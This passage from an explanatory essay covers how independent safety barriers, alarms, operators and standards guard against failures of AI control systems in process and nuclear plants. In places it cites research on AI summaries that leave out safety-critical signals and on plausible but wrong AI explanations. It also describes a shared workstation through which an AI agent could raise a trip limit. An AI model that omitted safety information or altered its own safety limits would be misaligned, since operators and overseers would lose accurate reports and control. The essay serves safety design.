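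The high proportion of attacks in the data also makes the results look better than they would in a working plant. About 12% of the SWaT test samples come from attacks, according to *SRLR* (2025). If a detector flags 80% of attack samples and 1% of normal ones, about 92% of its alarms on this data would be correct. In a plant where one sample in 10,000 is abnormal, fewer than 1% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

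### What an AI detector can add

Supporters of AI anomaly detectors have a fair reply to much of this, which is that a fixed limit watches one reading while a trained program can watch fifty together. Suppose the reactor's feed and cooling flow normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. One morning the feed is one standard deviation above average and the cooling flow is one below. Neither would reach a limit set at three standard deviations. But engineers have a measure of unusual combinations, Hotelling's T², which for two readings *a* and *b* with correlation *r* is:

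*T² = (a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²)*

When both readings are expressed in standard deviations from average, the result is 20. During normal operation, the result should exceed 11.8 only 0.27% of the time. If both flows had been one standard deviation above average, the result would have been about 1.

This calculation needs no AI, but neural networks and related methods can also learn nonlinear relationships. In *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025), a standard linear method detected none of several weakened Tennessee Eastman faults, while nonlinear methods detected some. In Blakely's tests on a real sodium loop, however, long-established statistics performed far better than neural networks. Owners therefore need results from their own plant before they choose a method.

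The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) examined an AI detector of this kind in an exercise called RegLab. About 30 regulators, operators, vendors and technologists met in Toronto in October 2025, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. They worked through a mock safety case for a program that looks for anomalies in a nuclear plant's live data. According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants expected earlier detection of deviations, better safety margins and possibly lower costs. They also concluded that an AI's explanations are not sufficient where the safety consequences are high, and that several layers of protection remain essential.

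Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physical model, or using the AI only to supplement conventional analysis. The exercise tested no detector, so it is evidence of what informed people would accept, not of how well the technology works. But the Tennessee Eastman results support the participants' caution about explanations. Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared the links between variables that their network relied on most with 22 known physical connections in the plant. None of the network's top ten links matched a known connection, while four of the top ten from a simple correlation did. An operator who used the network's links to find the cause of an alarm could easily look in the wrong place.

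RegLab's participants also considered using the AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits, and insisted on diverse and redundant barriers in that case. If the owner of the hypothetical reactor trusted an AI detector enough to raise the working temperature from 80 to 90 °C, the process safety time would fall from ten minutes to seven and a half. The detector's earlier warning might then only make up for the two and a half minutes lost.

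A detector adds protection if it uses signals that the trip does not use, such as valve positions and heat transfer, and if the fault develops slowly enough for someone to respond. It should also have its own data and training, so that it does not repeat the control AI's mistakes. Suppose half of the reactor's 0.1 demands on the trip each year come from slow faults, and the detector lets operators fix 80% of those in time but gives no useful warning of sudden ones. Demands would then fall to 0.06 a year. If the trip still fails one time in a hundred, accidents would fall from 0.001 to 0.0006 a year.

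If the owner removed the trip and relied on the detector alone, all of those 0.06 demands per year would become accidents, or about one every 17 years. A more sensitive detector that had to shut the plant down by itself would not be a practical replacement either. The best method in *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* flagged 5.9% of normal samples on average, which would produce about 28 false shutdown signals a day at one sample every three minutes.

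## When the operator and the AI rely on the same software

An early warning prevents an accident only if somebody responds to it, and in most plants that person is a control room operator. Operators count as a barrier if they can notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do, and do it before harm occurs.

Suppose the invented reactor has an alarm at 90 °C. After a sudden loss of cooling, the alarm sounds at 2.5 minutes, and the contents reach 120 °C 7.5 minutes later. The operator might take 30 seconds to notice the alarm, 3 minutes to find the cause, 1 minute to decide what to do and 1 minute to open the emergency water by hand. The water then needs 2 minutes to stop the temperature rise. These steps take 7.5 minutes in total, which leaves no margin, so the owner should not count on the operator in this case. An operator has plenty of time to act on slower dangers,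 such as scale building up in the cooling jacket over months.

By convention, engineers usually assume that an operator with enough time fails to respond correctly to an alarm about one time in ten. This assumption depends on several conditions. The alarm has to be separate from whatever caused the danger and from the other barriers in the calculation. It should have one clear meaning and call for one action, which the plant has written down and the operators have practised. An operator has to be at the desk and not already busy with many other alarms. Many companies also require that the operator have at least ten minutes to respond, and some require much more.

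AI mainly threatens the condition that the alarm must be independent of the cause of the demand. Suppose the reactor has 0.1 demands a year, all slow enough for the operator to deal with. If the operator fails on one in ten and the trip fails on one in a hundred, there will be 0.0001 accidents a year. Now suppose half of the demands start with wrong data that reaches both the AI and the operator's screen. The operator misses all of those and one in ten of the rest, so the operator's chance of failure rises from 0.1 to 0.55. With an independent trip, there will be 0.00055 accidents a year, more than five times as many. If the trip uses the same wrong data, there will be about 0.05 accidents a year, or one every 20 years.

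### What the approving operator can see

Plants often present human approval as the safeguard on an AI that gives advice. With the mismatched transmitter, the AI reads 60 °C when the contents are at 80 °C and recommends closing the cooling valve a little. The operator's screen also shows 60 °C, which makes the recommendation sensible, so the operator approves it. A more careful operator or a supervisor asked to countersign would approve it too.

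Operator approval helps when the data are right but the AI's judgement is wrong. If an AI trained on winter data recommends no change on a hot day while the screen shows 88 °C and rising, an experienced operator will probably reject the recommendation. But when the data are wrong, approval adds no independent detection unless the operator has another source of information.

Wrong data can mislead the operator in less obvious ways than a wrong number on a screen. A display frozen at 80 °C looks the same as one showing a steady temperature. During the Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, operators saw normal readings while the attack damaged their centrifuges. Alarm software can also hide a danger. Suppose a program groups related alarms to avoid flooding the operator, and hides a high-temperature alarm because it wrongly treats the heat as a harmless side effect of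 filling the vessel. If the AI that runs the cooling gets its list of active alarms from the same program, neither the AI nor the operator will react.

An AI summary can mislead without containing a false statement. At the end of a shift, the AI might correctly report that the temperature is steady at 80 °C, that there are no alarms and that production is above plan, but leave out that the cooling valve has gradually opened from 40% to 95%. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns this kind of omission, in which a model given a set task leaves out safety-critical signals that it would otherwise report. An omission is harder for an operator to catch than a strange statement because nothing in the summary prompts a question.

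Written explanations have a similar weakness. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) found that some AI-written explanations in an electricity-supply setting were well formed but wrong. The paper assumes, but does not test, that these would mislead an operator. Adelard says more generally that some AI errors have no visible symptom, because a wrong but highly plausible output looks like a right one.

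*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) explains that reactor operators learn to trust their control panels because the instruments are reliable and predictable. Operators can usually spot unexpected behaviour easily, for instance by comparing channels or looking at an alternate instrument. The Canadian, British and American regulators worry that people who trust an AI completely will stop checking and no longer be an effective backup. Even a diligent operator can only catch a wrong reading by comparing instruments if the readings reach the control room by different routes, because two numbers on one screen may come from the same data store.

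### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It left 50 million people without electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The official report, *August 14th Blackout* by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes what happened in the control room of FirstEnergy, the company whose lines failed first.

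Grid operators cannot watch thousands of measurements at once, so they rely on alarms to alert them when a line has disconnected or a voltage has passed its limit. At about 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing an alarm, and new data accumulated until its buffers overflowed. The program produced no more alarms, and the company had no system to warn operators that it had stopped. The rest of the computer system mostly went on collecting correct measurements. Operators could have found these by paging through their displays, but they had no reason to, because a lack of alarms normally meant that the grid had no problems.

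When the server running the alarm program failed at 14:41, its software moved automatically to the backup, including the stalled alarm program, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The IT staff received automatic alerts about both failures but did not tell the operators. They restarted the main server by 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, because its start-up checks showed every program running. The alarm program was still frozen, and nobody asked the operators whether alarms were arriving.

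The screens and paper charts also showed signs of the failure. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Pens on the paper charts drew flat lines at the last valid measurement, and there is no indication that any operator noticed. A few charts with direct analogue connections kept working all afternoon, but they mainly showed the grid's frequency, which was of little use for finding a lost power line.

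Meanwhile, three major lines touched trees that had grown too tall and disconnected, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Each loss pushed more power onto the lines that remained. People outside the control room could see parts of this and kept calling:

| Time | Caller | What the caller reported | What FirstEnergy's operators did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring power company | A line the two companies shared had disconnected and reconnected at 14:27 | Replied that they had seen nothing, and did not pursue it |
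| 15:19 | AEP | Equipment at the substation confirmed the event | Replied that they had no alarms and so saw no problem |
| From 15:35 | Two power stations and another FirstEnergy control centre | Voltage spikes and activated fault recorders | Suspected a fault, but on somebody else's system |
| 15:36 | MISO, the regional coordinator | A line at risk of overload | Investigated, by the company's account |
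| 15:42 | Perry nuclear power station | Continuing voltage swings, and doubt about how long the plant could stay connected | One operator reported the computer problem to IT at about this time |
| 15:45 | AEP | More overloaded lines | Recognised that the shared line was out |

At 15:42, the operator told the IT staff, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers." By then the alarms had been silent for 88 minutes. Only a complete restart would have fixed the system, but the company decided against it because operators would have had even less information during the restart. At 15:48, an operator sent staff to a substation to check conditions there. Another major line disconnected just before 16:06, and the failure spread out of control.

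The Task Force calculated that the operators could have prevented the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last line failed. They had 24 minutes to do this after the 15:42 call, but they had no simulator training for emergencies and no wall map of the network showing which lines were out. They also rarely told each other what callers had said.

MISO might have caught the problem, but its analysis software was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. An analyst had fixed a data error, forgotten to switch automatic operation back on, and gone to lunch. When staff discovered this, missing information about another line delayed the repair. The failure was separate from FirstEnergy's, so having two control centres with different software did not guarantee that one would be working.

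The alarm fault hid the danger from the people whose job was to respond, but it did not cause the danger, which came from power lines touching trees. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report by the grid reliability organisation NERC, does not list the alarm processor as a cause at all. It attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. That seems fair for the trees and the training, but it understates how much the silent alarms influenced those decisions. For more than an hour, callers gave the operators independent evidence, which the operators rejected because it disagreed with their screens. An AI adviser that read the same alarm log would have agreed with the operators and probably made the callers seem even less credible.

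### How often people follow wrong advice

*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper for the PSAM 18 risk assessment conference, distinguishes two mistakes people make when they rely too much on automation. In an *error of omission*, they fail to act because the system did not alert them, as at FirstEnergy. In an *error of commission*, they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Researchers call the tendency behind both *automation bias*.

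Experiments give very different figures for how often this happens. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An operator who did only as well as the very experienced readers would fail more than half the time when the AI was wrong, far more often than the one failure in ten usually credited.

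Other studies look more reassuring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), while correct advice led them to fix a wrong one in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials in an identification task, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy.

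These percentages can't be compared directly, because the 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anybody. If the AI had been wrong in a fifth of them, for example, the same 38 cases would have been about a third of those where it could have misled someone. A plant owner needs to know how often operators fail when the AI is wrong. The mammogram study is more useful because it measured this, although its simulated AI was wrong far more often than anybody would accept in a control room.

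Operators with experience of real emergencies can still follow bad automated advice. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots had to choose an airport for a diversion. The AI recommended Hanover, which the company also preferred but which was running out of capacity. One of the eight pilots without AI chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with six, four and three in three groups of eight with different forms of AI support. With groups this small, chance could explain some of the difference. Stein also cites cockpit simulations in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying they would not.

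Explanations from the AI may not help operators much when it is wrong. In a study of hospital diagnosis described by Stein, accurate AI raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also explained its answers, accuracy was still 9.1 points below baseline, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Adding a colleague may not help either. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag.

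The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. An operator who has to walk to another building to check a thermometer will presumably check it less often than one who can look up at a dial.

### Evidence from control rooms

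Control-room studies are closer to the invented reactor, but few test what happens when the AI is wrong. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes 92 people, mostly engineering students, who handled three faults on a simulated formaldehyde plant. One of four groups had an AI that recommended what to do. Many in that group preferred the on-screen procedures, and when the AI and the procedures seemed to conflict, participants stopped using the AI. Some used it only when they had no time to follow the procedures properly.

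This looks like the opposite of automation bias, but the session lasted only two hours, half of it training, and an operator who has seen a year of good advice may behave quite differently. The use of AI under time pressure is also a concern, because people then have the least time to check it. The experiment compared types of support and did not include deliberately wrong advice, so it cannot show how often operators would have followed such advice.

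The benefits of AI support are easier to demonstrate. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without AI support on a formaldehyde plant simulator. Among its 47 participants, it reports lower perceived workload and better awareness of the situation with AI support. It also cites an experiment with 32 graduate students in which a program that helped identify the right procedure for a nuclear plant upset reduced errors by 25%. An owner who rejected all such tools for fear of automation bias would give up a real gain. However, that gain comes when the software works, and the operator's value as a barrier depends on how they perform when it fails.

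In one test using a simulated nuclear plant, a computerised procedure displayed a green tick beside conditions that the plant did not meet. Unlicensed operators at a training centre failed to identify these errors. In a follow-up at a power station's training simulator, the crew checked everything because their training and working rules required it. This checking can add to the shift supervisor's workload.

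### Instruments and buttons that bypass the computers

The most direct remedy is to give operators information and controls that don't pass through the software. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's policy on digital common-cause failures dates from July 1993, and the Commission approved an expansion of it in May 2023, according to the NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls*. The policy's fourth point calls for main control room displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital safety system and different in kind from it. Operators can then follow the most important measurements and start the critical safety functions by hand, even if a software fault has disabled the computers.

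The owner of the hypothetical reactor could fit another thermometer in a separate pocket and wire it directly to a dial on the control-room wall, with a red mark at 90 °C. A button next to the dial would close the feed valve by cutting its power. When the mismatched transmitter made the screen show 80 °C, the dial would show 107 °C.

When any two instruments disagree, the operator should stop the feed before looking for the faulty one. Adelard's account of how people handle AI errors supports this order because it separates controlling an error (stopping further harm) from correcting it. But if the plant punishes operators for every lost batch, they will be tempted to trust whichever reading lets production continue.

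A dial helps only if it measures the right thing. FirstEnergy's analogue charts kept working through the computer failure but did not show which lines were out. An emergency stop button also has to work, and some supervisors at Buncefield did not know that theirs had never been connected. Technicians should therefore include both dials and buttons in the proof tests. No plant can duplicate thousands of measurements with dials on a wall, so the owner has to choose the few that reveal an unsafe condition, and these will probably miss a danger that nobody thought of.

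Operators do not watch a dial constantly, so the dial also needs its own alarm. A contact on the dial could sound a horn at 90 °C without relying on the alarm software. One drawback of this simple design is that the horn would sound during a planned hot cleaning cycle as well as during a runaway.

### Checking that the alarms still work

An alarm system also needs a way to show that it is still working. Checking that the program is active would not have been enough at FirstEnergy, where the restart checks passed while the alarms stayed frozen. A better method is to feed a harmless test alarm into the start of the chain every ten minutes, with a separate timer that sounds a buzzer if the test alarm does not reach the operator's desk. FirstEnergy's operators would then have known by about 14:25 that their alarms had failed, before AEP's first call and 40 minutes before the first of the three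 lines failed.

This test would reveal a stalled program, a broken link or a dead screen, but, like a watchdog timer, it would not detect a wrong temperature reading. The plant also needs a rule for what operators do when the buzzer sounds, such as taking control away from the AI and reading the main instruments by hand every few minutes. IT staff should call the control room before and after they restart anything.

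People in the field can check equipment without relying on a screen, by reading a local gauge, feeling whether a pipe is cold or seeing which way a valve is set. But this takes time. FirstEnergy sent staff to the substation only 18 minutes before the failure spread, and the invented reactor allows only ten minutes. Field reports can also be wrong. A tree-trimming crew saw one of FirstEnergy's lines fail but told the control room it was a different line. Regular rounds are therefore more useful than emergency visits. An operator who compares the local thermometer with the screen once a shift would find the mismatched transmitter within hours, though perhaps not soon enough to prevent the overheating.

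### Practice without the AI

Independent instruments are of little use to operators who have forgotten how to run the plant with them. Stein recommends that people regularly do selected tasks without AI and form their own judgement on important questions before they see the AI's answer. These proposals are for staff who review safety documents over weeks or months, so they need some adapting for a control room. An operator on the reactor could note the expected cooling flow before opening the AI's recommendation, but nobody should have to do that during an emergency. Regular shifts under manual control, with the trip in service throughout, would be more practical.

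Plants can also run exercises that test whether operators recognise mistakes in the AI's advice, as Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. Stein similarly suggests inserting deliberate errors and tracking how many of them people find. According to Stein, aviation training reduces automation bias more when trainees experience automation failures than when instructors only warn them, but it does not eliminate the bias.

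A drill for the invented reactor should take place on a simulator, since deliberately wrong advice could be dangerous on the real plant. It should include cases where the AI and the main screen show the same false temperature and only the independent dial is right. Without these cases, the drill would test whether operators can spot bad reasoning, but not whether they check the dial.

It takes many drills to justify the usual credit. If operators missed one AI error in ten, they would still pass 20 drills in a row about 12% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that they miss no more than one in ten, the owner would need 29 independent drills without a single miss. At one drill a month, that would take almost two and a half years, and by then the operators or the AI model might have changed. Operators who know that a drill is likely will also be more alert than on an ordinary night shift.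 Until the owner has such evidence, the cautious assumption is that the operator will miss any AI error that also appears on the screen, and the calculation should give no credit for approval in those cases.

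## How independence is required and shown

Owners have to be as cautious about the control system as about the operator. One of the few numerical rules on independence comes from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. Under this rule, the owner of the hypothetical reactor would have to assume that the trip logic inside its control system fails at least one time in ten, even if the logic had passed a thousand tests in a row.

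### Standards for process plants

IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to chemical works, refineries and similar plants. IEC 61511 requires the control system to be separate enough from the safety instrumented system that it cannot undermine it. The two systems may share items, but the owner has to justify each one.

According to a podcast from Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, an owner may count on a protection inside the control system to reduce risk by at most a factor of ten, unless it is built to the full standard. The owner may count no more than two such protections in one accident scenario, and the standard allows only one if the control system itself caused the initial failure. Each protection must also be independent of that initial failure, whatever its cause. Ed Marszal, the presenter, adds that a control system's hot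 standby, a second controller ready to take over, is not redundancy.

The factor of ten is a convention, but it allows for some shared faults. Suppose the trip logic fails on 1% of ordinary demands and on every demand caused by a fault it shares with the AI. It will still fail on fewer than 10% of all demands if shared faults cause no more than about 9% of them. If they cause half of all demands, the trip will fail about half the time, five times as often as the owner assumed.

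Both standards are formally voluntary, but regulators in Britain and the United States treat IEC 61511 as recognised good practice, so an owner who departs from it should expect to have to show that the alternative is as safe.

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, found that the processes in existing standards did not address AI and had deterred its use. A third edition of IEC 61508 is being prepared. According to BSI, the British standards body, the draft software part sorts software into classes that relate to AI. IEC lists new requirements on common-cause failures in the hardware part. Voting on that part was due to close on 13 November 2026.

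For now, the most relevant document is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. The invented reactor's trip belongs to the last group. The certification company Nemko points out that the report is informative rather than mandatory. Its successor, TS 22440, will have a part on requirements, but was still in preparation in spring 2026, when comments closed on the draft of its part on examples.

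### Advice from cybersecurity agencies

In December 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The American agency CISA and its Australian counterpart led the work. The guidance is voluntary and covers AI in *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment.

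Its firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It recommends keeping a person involved where AI actively controls equipment, and having a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. It also favors designs that push data out of the plant network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent connection into that network. A one-way link would stop an AI in a supplier's cloud from changing the reactor's trip limit, but it would not address the risk from a shared thermometer.

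### What nuclear regulators ask for

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1993 policy on digital protection systems required applicants to assume that a software fault disabled the same function in every channel at once, and to analyze each accident in the plant's safety analysis on that assumption. If the fault could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse way to perform that function, as well as the independent displays and manual controls described earlier. The policy is not a regulation, but the Commission's staff apply it when they review designs.

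According to the NRC, its staff asked in August 2022 to expand the policy so that applicants could use risk calculations to justify how much diversity a highly safety-significant system needs. The Commission approved the request with edits on 25 May 2023. An applicant may now argue that a shared software failure adds too little risk to matter, or that measures other than diversity deal with it adequately. If neither argument succeeds, the plant still needs a diverse backup. After the approval, the staff began updating Branch Technical Position 7-19, the guidance that reviewers use.

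Risk calculations need failure probabilities, but CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state in their 2024 paper that there is currently no way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. They suggest that confidence may have to come from the surrounding design, and in many cases from the simplest possible technology used alongside the AI. They present the paper as neither requirements nor guidance.

It also warns that an AI can indirectly put extra demands on a reactor protection system it has no connection to. For example, if an AI recommends less maintenance on a nuclear plant's turbine, the turbine could have more unnecessary shutdowns, each of which can trip the reactor.

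The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published *Regulatory sandboxing* in 2026, after seven months of workshops with industry on two proposed uses of AI. ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing British rules, which set goals and let the plant choose how to meet them. It concluded that the wider system often needs to include protection in case the AI fails. These findings are not a formal regulatory position, and ONR will judge each real application separately.

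### Listing what the cause and the detector share

None of these documents relieves the owner of the work of showing that a particular barrier is independent. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) asks for a "tangible argument for non-interference" from anyone who claims that an AI has no effect on safety functions. One way to build such an argument takes four steps:

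1. List everything the AI needs in order to run the plant, and everything the barrier needs in order to detect danger and act. Include documents, tools and people as well as equipment.
2. Mark each item that appears in both lists.
3. Assume that each shared item fails in the most harmful way, even if another way is more likely.
4. Check that something else would still detect the danger and stop it within the process safety time.

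Suppose the invented reactor has a proper safety instrumented system, with its own thermometer, logic and feed valve. Five shared items remain.

| Shared item | Most harmful failure | What still protects the reactor | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water main | Bursts, so the jacket and the emergency supply both run dry | The trip closes the feed but has no water | A separate tank of emergency water |
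| Calibration instrument | Makes both thermometers read 25 °C low | Nothing, since the trip would not start until 125 °C | A different instrument for the trip |
| Engineering workstation | Lets someone, or an AI agent, raise the trip limit to 130 °C | Nothing | A separate workstation and a key switch |
| Power supply | Voltage sags, so both readings are wrong while the feed valve stays open | Possibly nothing | A separate supply, and a relay that closes the feed valve at low voltage |
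| Recipe file | Gives the runaway temperature as 120 °C when it is really 95 °C | Nothing, since a trip at 100 °C is too late | A second team that measures the limit itself |

A complete power failure is more likely than a sagging voltage, but it is harmless here because the feed valve closes by itself. An owner who considered only the more likely failure would mark the power supply as safe.

The table covers one failure at a time, but at Buncefield the gauge stuck when the backup switch was already not working. The owner should therefore repeat the last step with each failure that could have gone unnoticed since the previous proof test.

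Dependence can also come from the order of the steps, as in one of ONR's two cases. An AI would pick out certain items of nuclear waste on camera, and a gamma detector that uses no AI would then check their radioactivity. The two methods rely on different physics, but the detector checks the items the AI has identified, so it may never check one the AI missed. The AI currently finds about 80% of the items it is meant to pick out, so a good safety case would have to cover what happens to the other 20%.

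### A robot on a storage pond

In *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, Anderson and Dennis (2023) work through a fuller example, a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel. The robot uses AI to recognise what is in its camera images. The main danger they consider is that the robot collides with the pond or its contents.

Two designs have been proposed to prevent the robot from colliding with an obstacle. In the simpler one, whiskers around the robot press small switches when they touch something, and a relay cuts the power to the propellers. This design cannot steer the robot around the obstacle, but engineers can analyse it thoroughly and could use it now. The other design adds a separate collision sensor, such as lidar or ultrasound, and a rule-based program that chooses how to avoid the obstacle. Engineers would verify the program mathematically,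 but the tools to do this for real use are not ready.

*Argument A1.2.2.3.3.4.4.3.2.1.1.4.1*, a page of the published safety case, examines the independence of the second design. It gives no safety credit to the AI that interprets the images. The rule-based program receives the AI's output, but the collision sensor and a timer can override it. The sensor, program and motor controller share a compartment, a power source and voltage-regulating electronics. The page counts this as segregation from the AI, which is reasonable because a fault in the AI's electronics has few ways to reach these components.

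However, one power fault could now affect every step from detecting the obstacle to steering away from it. If the power source failed completely, the propellers would stop, which is the robot's safe state. A fault in the shared voltage electronics could be worse. The propellers have separate voltage electronics, so they could keep turning after the sensor failed and the controller froze. The robot would then depend on a watchdog timer, or on motors that stop when they receive no new commands. The whiskers would be safer in this case, provided the relay opens whenever it loses power.

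### Fault injection

A table like the reactor's is an argument that still needs to be tested. In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately introduce faults and check whether the barriers respond. To test protection against an AI, they disconnect the AI and send the worst commands it could give, without having to estimate how likely it is to give them.

IET lists words that help engineers think of deviations, including "none", "too much", "too little", "too early", "too late" and "opposite". On the reactor, "none" could mean no cooling water and "too much" could mean the fastest possible feed. CISA recommends starting on test equipment and moving gradually to more realistic set-ups, including real hardware connected to a simulation.

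Suppose the engineers first shut the cooling valve at the normal feed rate, and the trip stops the temperature rise in time. They then repeat the test with a feed fast enough to warm the contents by 8 °C a minute. The trip still takes 171 seconds to stop the rise, so the temperature would reach about 123 °C. The reactor fails the test, although either fault alone might have looked acceptable.

The order of commands matters too. An AI could first let unreacted feed build up at a steady 80 °C and then close the cooling valve. A test that sets every output to its extreme value at once would miss this. Testing every combination is impractical, because ten outputs with six deviations each give about 60 million combinations, even ignoring order. A physical limit on the feed removes many of these cases.

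The engineers should also inject faults into shared items. For example, they can freeze the data store, replay an hour of old readings, or set the wrong transmitter range. They should also log in with the AI's own account and try to change the trip limit. If they can change it, there is a serious problem.

Fault injection tests only whether the barrier copes with a bad command, whatever produced it, so it avoids the difficulty of testing the AI itself. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC consider that testing alone cannot give significant assurance that most AI systems are safe, because these systems have too many internal states.

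With fault injection, engineers can test only the faults they think of, and a test based on the wrong runaway temperature will still pass. Fault injection also doesn't measure how often the AI will need to be stopped. Adelard left failure frequency out of its risk table because that frequency may be hard to determine for AI. The owner therefore has to choose a cautious figure for how often the AI will need to be stopped.

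### How independence is lost

A barrier can pass every test when the plant opens and later lose its independence through changes that each seem sensible. *Bypasses* are the most familiar example. Suppose technicians disable the reactor's trip for ten hours a month while they work on it. That is 1.4% of the year, but it raises the trip's chance of failing on a demand from 1% to about 2.4%. The increase is larger if the work coincides with start-ups, when demands are more likely. Anderson and Dennis warn that operators may ignore or disable a guard that has to act too often, so an erratic AI can lead them to bypass the guard that protects against it.

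Limits can move a little at a time. After a few false shutdowns, the owner might raise the trip from 100 to 103 °C, then to 106 and later 109 °C. At 109 °C, contents warming by 4 °C a minute are 165 seconds from loss of control, but the trip needs 171 seconds. The trip would still pass its proof test at the new setting.

An update shared by two separate systems can give both the same fault at the same time. If one supplier provides both the control and the safety software, the owner can update one and watch it for a month before updating the other. New network links are harder to notice. A supplier may ask for a two-way connection to diagnose faults remotely, or a technician may give the AI the safety thermometer's reading after the AI's own thermometer breaks, intending to do so only for the weekend.

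ONR warns that both planned upgrades to AI and unplanned shifts in the data may invalidate earlier assurance. It recommends assessing the impact of each change, since not every change needs complete revalidation. The reactor's owner could recheck the list of shared items after each change to the AI, the safety system or the network, and once a year regardless. Every bypass should have an expiry time, and only someone outside the production team should be able to extend it.

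Two pieces of official advice could speed up the erosion if owners apply them carelessly. ONR suggests starting with strict controls, some of which operators may safely remove once experience shows them to be unnecessary. This works for controls that experience has tested, but four uneventful years at Yokkaichi showed little about whether its barriers would catch a serious mistake. CISA expects that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed limits towards anomaly detection as plants gain experience. The tests on simulated and real plants described earlier support adding anomaly detectors to fixed limits, but give little reason to replace the limits.

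### How much diversity is enough?

The Commission's 2023 decision did not settle an old disagreement among engineers about diverse equipment. This equipment costs money to buy and maintain. It can also shut the plant down by mistake, and restarting the plant is itself dangerous. Supporters of the change can fairly argue that a rule that ignores risk makes owners spend money on faults that hardly matter. Such a rule may also discourage owners from replacing worn-out analogue equipment with better digital systems.

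Opponents can reply that the calculation is weakest for faults that nobody has thought of, because a risk model doesn't include them. Diversity is most useful against these faults, since a backup of a different kind can protect against them. For the invented reactor, ordinary test results and a standard beta factor gave an accident rate 85 times too low.

Suppose a plant adds another diverse trip that fails on one demand in a hundred, shares no faults with the existing trips, and causes a false shutdown once in ten years. The new trip reduces overall risk only if it prevents more accidents than its false shutdowns and the restarts after them cause.

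| Existing protection | Accidents prevented per year | The extra trip does more harm than good if restarts cause accidents more often than |
|---|---|---|
| One trip, blind to 5% of demands | 0.0059 | 1 in 17 |
| One trip, no shared faults | 0.00099 | About 1 in 100 |
| Two diverse trips, both blind to 1% of demands | 0.0010 | About 1 in 100 |
| Two diverse trips, no shared faults | 0.0000099 | About 1 in 10,000 |

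A second trip is almost certainly worth having. The value of a third depends on whether the first two share a fault that affects even 1% of demands. To rule that out with 95% confidence, the owner would need about 300 realistic demands without a joint failure. At one demand every ten years, that would take 3,000 years of operation. Tests could provide the evidence much faster, but only if they resembled the demands the plant will face.

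Engineers may be able to do better than this for a simple digital trip by examining or proving every line of its program, and then the risk-based option seems reasonable. They cannot do that for an AI, and the regulators say that its failure probability has no accepted measure. An owner who uses a risk calculation to remove the last barrier that shares nothing with the AI would therefore be relying on a number that nobody knows how to obtain. The 1993 approach is safer for an AI. Engineers assume that the AI fails, along with everything that shares its data or code, and keep a simple trip that still works.
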